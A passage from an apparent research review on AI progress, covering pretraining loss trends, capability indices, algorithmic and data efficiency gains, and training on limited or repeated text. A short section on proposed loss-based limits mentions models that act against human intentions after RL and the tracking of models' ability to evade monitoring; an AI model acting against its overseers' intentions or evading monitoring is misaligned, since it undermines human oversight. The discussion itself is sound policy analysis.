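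This cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came almost two years after the switch, but it could have exaggerated the contrast by making the preceding years look too flat. It would also change the estimate based on GPT-4.5, whose gain over GPT-4 would more than double. Larger runs could then account for most of the later fall instead of about a third. The 5% is invented, but a correction that modest could reverse the conclusion about what drove the acceleration.

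OpenAI probably has the data to settle much of this. Raschka proposes plotting loss against training compute. The 2026 models would lie further along the old curve if larger runs explain their lower loss, and below it if OpenAI has found better methods. Reporting loss per character of text instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem, and testing on several kinds of text would address Ord's objection. The number of training tokens would show whether any new methods also need less data, which can't be determined from the published losses.

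Separating the effect of a backlog of human ideas from that of AI help would be harder, because it would require a record of when each improvement was found and how much of the work AI did. Without such a record, the best evidence will be whether the fast trend continues.

### Gains that loss does not register

Loss cannot measure what a model gains from RL, and OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how large those gains are. Anthropic's internal capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, give similar results.

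| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 18 points on the ECI. Models that do not reason in writing have improved by about 6 points a year, so the gap equals about three years of their progress. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and came third in capability.

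One reason is that o1 and o3 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A loss test doesn't allow this, because the model must assign a probability to the next token immediately. OpenAI accepts that such reasoning does not lower the loss. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 within about eight months.

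Ivanov compared open-weight models and estimated that progress of this kind added 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. He predicted each model's score from its pretraining loss and release date, so the effect of release date includes everything else that changed over time. That covers RL and any training that happened to resemble the benchmarks, which Sutskever suspected was common.

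Loss does not account for RL, which is central to a dispute over how to use it. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before o3, although o3 was more capable.

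*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's other objections. A company could, at almost no cost, alter its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as strong. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

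Besides loss, he would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The risk of manipulation is smaller when judging past progress than when enforcing a limit, because OpenAI trained these models before proposing a limit. The missing RL gains are an equally serious problem in both cases.

### The public index and its break in 2024

The ECI rose faster while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which estimated the date of the change from the data, found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person, accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The April date is five months before the first reasoning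 model, so these fitted dates are only approximate.

Epoch AI also fitted different curves to four measures of capability, three of which showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit those three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This suggests that reasoning models caused the acceleration, since a general speed-up should have helped the other models too.

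Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the ECI score of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153, while their loss changed little. Progress therefore did not depend on steady improvement in pretraining, and the plateau in loss is not good evidence of a general slowdown. This also fits Sutskever's view that scaling up pretraining was no longer enough, since the gains came from adding other methods to it.

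The 2024 acceleration may have occurred mostly at one company. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that progress sped up that year at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, when its rate of progress also roughly doubled. METR noted this later acceleration in its assessment of research at Anthropic, and some people attribute it to help from coding agents. nostalgebraist suspects instead that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic later, because each company sped up only once and the frontier is not advancing at four times its original pace. The data are sparse, however, and a doubling caused by AI help would look the same on the chart.

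### Why the indices did not bend in 2026

Growth in the ECI had not sped up again by July 2026, although the steep fall in loss that year might have been expected to speed it up if a lower loss makes a model more capable. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 seven months later, a rate of about 13 points a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's own capability index, the MCI, to follow skills that matter for AI research. The MCI shows no matching break in its trend either.

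Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR note on 5 December. They think a model's results depend on both how well it predicts each token and how effectively it uses many output tokens to work on a problem. The ECI and the MCI both allow flexible use of tokens, so a model can score well through long reasoning even if its base model has barely improved. The balance between these two strengths has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Better reasoning could have raised scores while loss was flat, and better prediction could have contributed some of the improvement instead in 2026.

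METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports. For the index to have stayed nearly straight, gains from using output tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from prediction sped up, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores whether that happened. Testing the same models with a small, fixed limit on output tokens would help to check the hypothesis. If it is right, scores under that limit should follow loss more closely and bend in 2026.

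The mismatch could also come from the scales. An ECI point depends on the statistical model that combines the benchmarks, so a rise from 150 to 155 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 135. A given fall in loss may also represent a different gain at 0.9 than at 0.8. In addition, the best models' ECI scores have become less certain. The 90% interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and more than 6 for Claude Fable 5, so a moderate acceleration over a few months could go unnoticed.

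GPT-5.6 Sol also came before the OpenAI models with the lowest losses, GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased November model. Anthropic's November model showed a sharp drop in loss and a jump in capability score, an early sign that the two measures may move together after all.

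## Experiments that separate data, algorithms and scale

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published don't show how much of their progress came from larger training runs. Researchers outside the companies have studied this by training models with old and new recipes under the same conditions, but only with small models.

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old recipe needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new recipe needs 10^20, the gain is threefold. Better training text and better model design both count, because both reduce the compute needed.

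### Estimates from published models

Most estimates of past progress come from statistics on already released models. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of these models and concluded that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Such estimates are shaky because the developers with the most compute often have the best methods too. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make estimated progress up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledged that this objection might be devastating. Estimates also depend on the approach used to calculate them, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found gains of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year using three different ones.

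Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute most of the progress at the frontier to scale. They related the scores of 809 models on a broad knowledge test to training compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. But that compute comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B and ends with GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Going by OpenAI's naming convention, GPT-4.5 used only about ten times the compute of GPT-4, an increase similar to the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

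### Yearly recipes and yearly data

In September 2026 Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates data from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ, among other things, in the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a scrape of the whole web. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best split between model size and amount of text at each compute budget.

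The researchers compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not compare losses, because a model predicts best the kind of text it trained on. At the largest budget, six years of better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Beren Millidge had argued much the same from experience in the field in the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

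The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. At about a third of the largest budget, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data and predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and another for the data. These sums accounted for 88% of the variance in scores, and the other 12% includes random noise. The separate compute gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but the combined improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This can happen even when scores are largely additive, because the amount of compute equivalent to an extra point differs between recipes.

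The relative effect of data and recipes also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which is rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that specialized material helps answer everyday questions in English. A programming benchmark might have ranked the collections differently.

Patel and Han warned against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Much of it made larger runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and chips can sit idle waiting for data. A change that keeps a run of 10^25 FLOP from failing may save no compute at 10^19, where the run would have succeeded anyway.

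They also suspected that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this by comparing training on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with training on five filtered versions of the same sample. Filtering helped a model with 15 million parameters, but for models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text worked best after enough passes through it.

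Using samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they projected that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they knew of, and nearly five years away if compute grows fivefold a year. So the suspicion was right about the direction, but filtering should remain useful for some time. It cannot keep producing gains forever, because most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment were selected from the same archive.

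### Changes whose benefit grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for Ho's 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. They swapped an older component into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

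Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a manageable range, earlier in each layer. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 5%. Together with the move from the LSTM, an earlier design, to the transformer, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues then added other papers' estimates for data, tokenizers and one further design change, which brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

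They found much of the missing factor by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can refer back to any earlier token directly. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The fitted curves imply that this advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount of compute they took as typical of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

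Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule adds another 3.7-fold gain, because the older rule's error grows with the compute budget. The remaining changes add 2.6-fold. The three figures multiply to about 3,360-fold, 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the reconstruction covers about 80% of Ho's estimate, and the transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

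Those totals come from extending the curve about five orders of magnitude past the data, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. The 3.7-fold figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule before switching to a different one, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The experiment gives good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but much weaker evidence about the size of that advantage in a frontier model.

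An algorithm is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used in training. Such an algorithm usually helps little, or even does harm, in small runs and helps more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. In the paper's made-up numbers, the design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25.

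For a company that starts with the older design and 10^20 FLOP, adopting mixture of experts at that scale would be equivalent to using 1.1 times as much compute. Keeping the old design and raising compute to 10^25 FLOP would be a 100,000-fold increase. Doing both would be equivalent to a 400,000-fold increase, because the new design is four times as efficient as the old one at the larger scale. If the two gains were independent, the combined increase would be 110,000-fold. The extra factor of 3.6 requires both research and scaling.

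The gain from mixture of experts is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as 2-fold at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20. The two estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. If it does, Gundlach and colleagues understated how much past progress depended on scale.

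### Research and scaling as complements

If ideas help mainly in large training runs, research and scaling are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. In that case, Sutskever draws too sharp a contrast between an age of scaling and an age of research, because a good idea may be worth little until someone can afford a large enough run.

Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate the size of the effect. It estimated that, with the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same ideas would have produced a 155-fold gain, nearly all of it from replacing the LSTM.

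Economists usually multiply the quality of algorithms by training compute, so that doubling either one doubles their index of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, and any further improvement requires more chips. This possibility is one reason to doubt that automated research would set off an intelligence explosion without more hardware.

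Scale dependence also makes historical rates of progress misleading. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, with its gain fixed at 2-fold. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new discovery, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant. The same problem affects attempts to divide the fall in OpenAI's loss between larger runs and better methods, since some of the methods may work only in larger runs.

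However, scale dependence cannot fully explain recent progress. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data more naturally explains gains at a fixed scale, though some of those gains may rely on compute that isn't counted. DistilBERT, a small model, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because it learned from the larger model's outputs. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

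### From small experiments to frontier models

Patel and Han's largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Experiments that small can lead researchers to discard an idea that would have helped a large model, or to keep one whose benefit disappears at larger scale. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

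*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of algorithmic changes could rise or fall as models grew from about 50 million to 110 million parameters. Two less resource-intensive forms of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer refers back to earlier tokens, reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 times its baseline. In the larger model the figures were 0.93 and 0.96, close to no change. A bundle of three changes that the paper had classed as useful at any scale improved efficiency 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. The experiments covered only two model sizes and stopped training early, so it is unclear how either trend would continue in larger models.

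Larger tests help but are expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, a small addition that lets neighbouring tokens share information, in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The model matched the ordinary version's best score on a knowledge test with about 30% less text, and the saving did not shrink across three model sizes. That run used roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, still about 10,000 times less than a frontier run.

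These experiments also cover only pretraining. Ho's best guess includes later training stages, which partly explains why it is much higher than the experimental results.

| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retrained models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
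| Ho and colleagues | Statistics on published models | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Statistics on 809 models, shared methods only | about 3-fold | not given |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including later training | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Patel and Han's range is narrow because it covers only the noise in their own runs, not the uncertainty about whether their results apply to larger runs. The tenfold yearly gain in Ho's guess would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho found it hard to believe that changes in algorithms alone could explain that much improvement, so he looked to data and scale dependence.

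AI companies could measure the effect of scale dependence at the frontier by training a model with their newest recipe and the previous year's compute. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the new one appears 3.3 times as efficient. With only 10^25 FLOP, the new recipe might match what the old one could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson suspects that the real difference is also modest, because companies probably compare recipes only a few months apart, which leaves compute little time to grow.

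## Experiments on learning more from a fixed amount of text

Patel and Han measured how much compute a better recipe saves when text is plentiful. Other researchers instead fix the amount of text and look for the lowest loss they can reach with any amount of compute. Children are one benchmark for how little text could be enough.

### Children and the BabyLM contests

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) adopts an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports pretraining a model on 15.5 trillion tokens. At about three words to every four tokens, that is at least 138,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard.

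BabyLM is a yearly contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a smaller track for 10 million. Entries in the first contest, in 2023, did well on grammar. One test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, and a model has to give the grammatical one a higher probability. The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85%, while Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. The best entries came within about three points of human scores.

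ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 on the overall score, 0.74 to 0.71, but only because of a single test of whether a model generalises from grammar or from superficial features, such as the presence of the word "the". Llama 2 did better on the language understanding tasks, 0.84 to 0.78, even though the contest entries had extra training on each task and Llama 2 was given only examples in its context window.

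The small models needed the extra training because they can barely learn from examples in context. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, tried to do without that training and concluded that 100 million words were too few. They cite evidence that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A paper that won an award at the same event found that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Training on as many words as a child encounters is therefore enough to teach a model most English grammar, but not the abilities that make language models useful. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the first contest, also say that the models don't learn grammar the way people do.

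Later contests have brought little further progress in the 100-million-word track. For the 2025 contest, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, under a new limit of ten passes over the text, and no entry matched its average score. Many teams in the first and third contests tried curriculum learning, which usually means training on easy material first, but it rarely helped. Changes to the model's design or to what it has to predict worked better.

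Word counts alone do not allow a fair comparison between children and Kimi K2. They leave out everything a child sees and touches, and the people who answer back. Kimi K2's text also covered law, chemistry and programming, which no 12-year-old has mastered. The factor of 140,000 is therefore not an estimate of how much less text a model could manage with.

Giving models other advantages that children have, such as images and interaction, has not helped so far. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry trained on images as well as text had beaten the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with a teacher model had beaten the text-only track. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) attributes the failure to benefit from richer input to current training methods. The mix of language may matter too. *Baby Scale* (2026), which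 trained models on the speech that individual children heard, emphasises the composition and coverage of that speech as well as its quantity.

### What 200 million tokens can yield

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, or roughly 150 million words, with no limit on compute. Most of the models had 300 million parameters, 30 times as many as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gives for that amount of text.

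With ordinary methods, extra compute soon stopped helping. Further passes over the text, called epochs, lowered the loss at first and then raised it. This is overfitting, in which the model memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict new text. Larger models also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

The usual defence is weight decay. At each step of training, the algorithm shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern found in thousands of documents does this all the time, while a quirk of one document does it rarely. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for their two largest. After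 they had also retuned the number of passes and the learning rate, loss fell steadily as models grew:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling N roughly halves the first term, which is about 0.17 for a model with 300 million parameters and 0.035 for one with 1.4 billion. The second term, 3.43, is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never reaches as the model grows. It estimates the best result this recipe could get from these 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. The formula has three adjustable constants, and the team fitted it to only four model sizes, so a close fit is not strong evidence by itself. Repeating the work with different random seeds moved the estimated asymptotes by at most 0.02.

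Several models together can do better than one large one. To build an ensemble, Kim and colleagues trained models separately on the same text, with different starting parameters and a different order of documents, and averaged their predictions. They cite a theory that each model picks up only some of the useful features in its data, so a group covers more of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more models were added, the loss approached 3.34. Training each model with more passes over the text and less weight decay made the individual models overfit more but improved the ensemble, whose loss then approached 3.27.

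Finally, they let the number and size of the models grow together, which gave an asymptote of 3.17. To express this as an amount of text, they trained standard models on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, the standard recipe needs 5.17 times as much text, a little over a billion tokens, to reach 3.17.

The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Their best single model gave the same benefit as 2.09 times as much. These figures are safer than the estimate for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The gains may be similar with more text, because the fitted curves for the different recipes had nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96, and nearly the same exponent. If two such curves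 share both, one recipe needs the same multiple of the other's text at every scale. But the fits covered only an eightfold range of text, and the team expected them to be noisy.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distilling it into a single model avoids most of that compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of generated and real text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36 and the best ordinary model of that size 3.57, so the new model kept 83% of the gain. More surprisingly, a new model trained with text from just one teacher of its own size outperformed that teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit, perhaps because it acts like an ensemble of itself and its teacher.

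The paper's largest number comes from a separate test on mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued the training of Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. Its average score on three mathematics tests depended heavily on how they did this:

| Training | Text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | 24.3% |
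| Standard settings | 4 billion tokens | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion tokens | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches, repeated passes | 4 billion tokens | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 billion tokens | 40.6% |
| Standard settings | 73 billion tokens | 39.2% |

The 17.5-fold gain refers to beating the result in the last row with the smaller amount of text. But the run on 73 billion tokens kept the settings of the team that had assembled the data, so the comparison reflects better tuning as well as better use of text. Smaller batches, which update the parameters after fewer examples, accounted for about four of the ten points gained over the standard settings. Weight decay, which was very important in the main experiment, did not help here. The abstract of the ICLR conference version does not include the 17.5-fold figure.

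None of these techniques is new. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers routinely used ensembles and strong regularisation (weight decay and similar ways to reduce overfitting) when language data sets were small. Learning the same amount from a few times less text does not seem to require the new principle of learning that Sutskever was looking for.

### How often to repeat a text

Most developers who are short of text will repeat it. In the largest experiments on this, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens, counting repeats (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*). With compute held constant, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Further repeats helped less and less, until adding compute made no difference.

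Their formula lets the value of repeated text fall to zero but not below, so it cannot describe a model that repetition makes worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of unique text therefore doubles the penalty for each extra pass. When compute is plentiful, a fuller version of the formula favours larger models and fewer passes.

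Lovelace and colleagues compared their formula with Muennighoff and colleagues' by training the models chosen with each for 500 million unique tokens. With 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the model chosen with the older formula had 950 million parameters, made seven passes over the data and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The model chosen with the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, made three passes and reached a better perplexity of 17.7. Under the older formula, doubling the compute from 10^19 FLOP had made perplexity worse, from 18.7 to 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%, which supports Kim and colleagues' main finding from separate experiments.

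How many passes over a text are useful depends on the training budget and the size of the model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimated that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With a budget of about 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. When models of different sizes shared the same text, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Going over one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats through training.

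Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less hopeful about large models. Their compute-data scaling law replaces the D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with D + ηD′. D is now the amount of fresh text, D′ is the amount of repeated or rephrased text, and η is the value of a repeated or rephrased token relative to a fresh one, from 0 to 1. In models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, the total benefit ηD′ levelled off as they added more repeated or rephrased text. For a given number of fresh tokens per parameter, it levelled off sooner in larger models.

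Their fitted constants imply that this ceiling falls quickly as models grow. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repeating the text endlessly would be equivalent to having about four times as much fresh text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only about one and a half times as much for a model with 7 billion. The figure for the larger model is an extrapolation, since it is more than ten times the size of any model they trained.

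Chai and Xiong found that repeats become more valuable with more training tokens per parameter, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to how Qin and colleagues calculated η. They did so by inverting a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in η. Chai and Xiong instead compared each repeated run with measured results on fresh text, which is more reliable, though the largest model in their main comparison had only 361 million parameters. They would also give a larger model fewer passes over the same text than a smaller one. Qin and colleagues' fitted constants imply that size makes almost no difference in that case, because the larger model has less text per parameter, which in their formula raises the value of repeats by about as much as its size lowers it.

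Another way to get more from repeated text is to change it slightly each time. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden, so that memorising the exact wording helped less. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

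Xu and colleagues also found that most of the apparent advantage of diffusion language models on scarce text came from comparing them with ordinary models that were poorly tuned. Diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, and several teams had reported that they make much better use of limited text. With the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, it was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The comparison is not exact, because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound.

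### Text written by models

A model can also rewrite the available text. In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Given plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone.

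Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. Training only on invented textbooks worked markedly worse than training on web pages, and the textbooks helped only as a minority of the mixture. The fitted curves also suggest that synthetic text benefits larger models less. Some researchers fear model collapse, a loss of quality and variety when models learn from the output of other models. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text but did see the predicted pattern with the textbooks. They tested only one round of training on generated text, while the theory mainly concerns many rounds.

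Unlike Kim and colleagues' figures, the speed-up of 5 to 10 times is not a gain in data efficiency. The ordinary text in this study was unfiltered Common Crawl. One style of rephrasing turned it into clear prose resembling Wikipedia, and the test set included Wikipedia. Some of the benefit probably came from cleaning up bad text, which careful filtering might also have done.

A stricter test is whether rewritten text helps a model predict the original kind of text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again used 200 million tokens and a model with 300 million parameters. They had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document up to 32 times. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, and then seemed to level off.

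Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", instead of shuffling them among the others, raised the gain to 1.64. Putting the original last worked best, perhaps because reconstructing a detailed text from looser versions is harder, and teaches more, than the reverse. Splitting each document into pieces and having Llama write a short explanation of how each piece led to the next produced a different kind of megadoc, which was worth 1.80 times the text. These gains, unlike those from simple rephrasing, showed little sign of levelling off.

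However, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, and some of its knowledge may have passed into the rewritten text. The team used Llama because a model trained on only 200 million tokens cannot follow instructions. They argue from other experiments that the gain does not come only from Llama's knowledge, but a full test would need a rewriter trained only on the text it rewrites.

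Qin and colleagues found that rephrasing beat repetition only for small models with little text. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repetition was already better at 190 million parameters, and they project that rephrasing becomes ineffective from about 7 billion. That projection may be too pessimistic, because their rewriter had only 1.7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that rewriters do not improve much beyond about 8 billion parameters, so a rewriter closer to that size might give better results.

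### Cost and use at the frontier

The most precise estimates come from experiments on very small amounts of text. Most of them used 200 million tokens, whereas Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, nearly 80,000 times as many.

| Method | Unique text used for the estimate | Worth in text | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times | A much larger model and eight passes |
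| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | Five such models, with more passes each |
| Hiding random tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million tokens | about 1.3 times | Two predictions per passage instead of one |
| Rephrasing and megadocs (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.48 to 1.80 times | Up to 32 generated texts per document |

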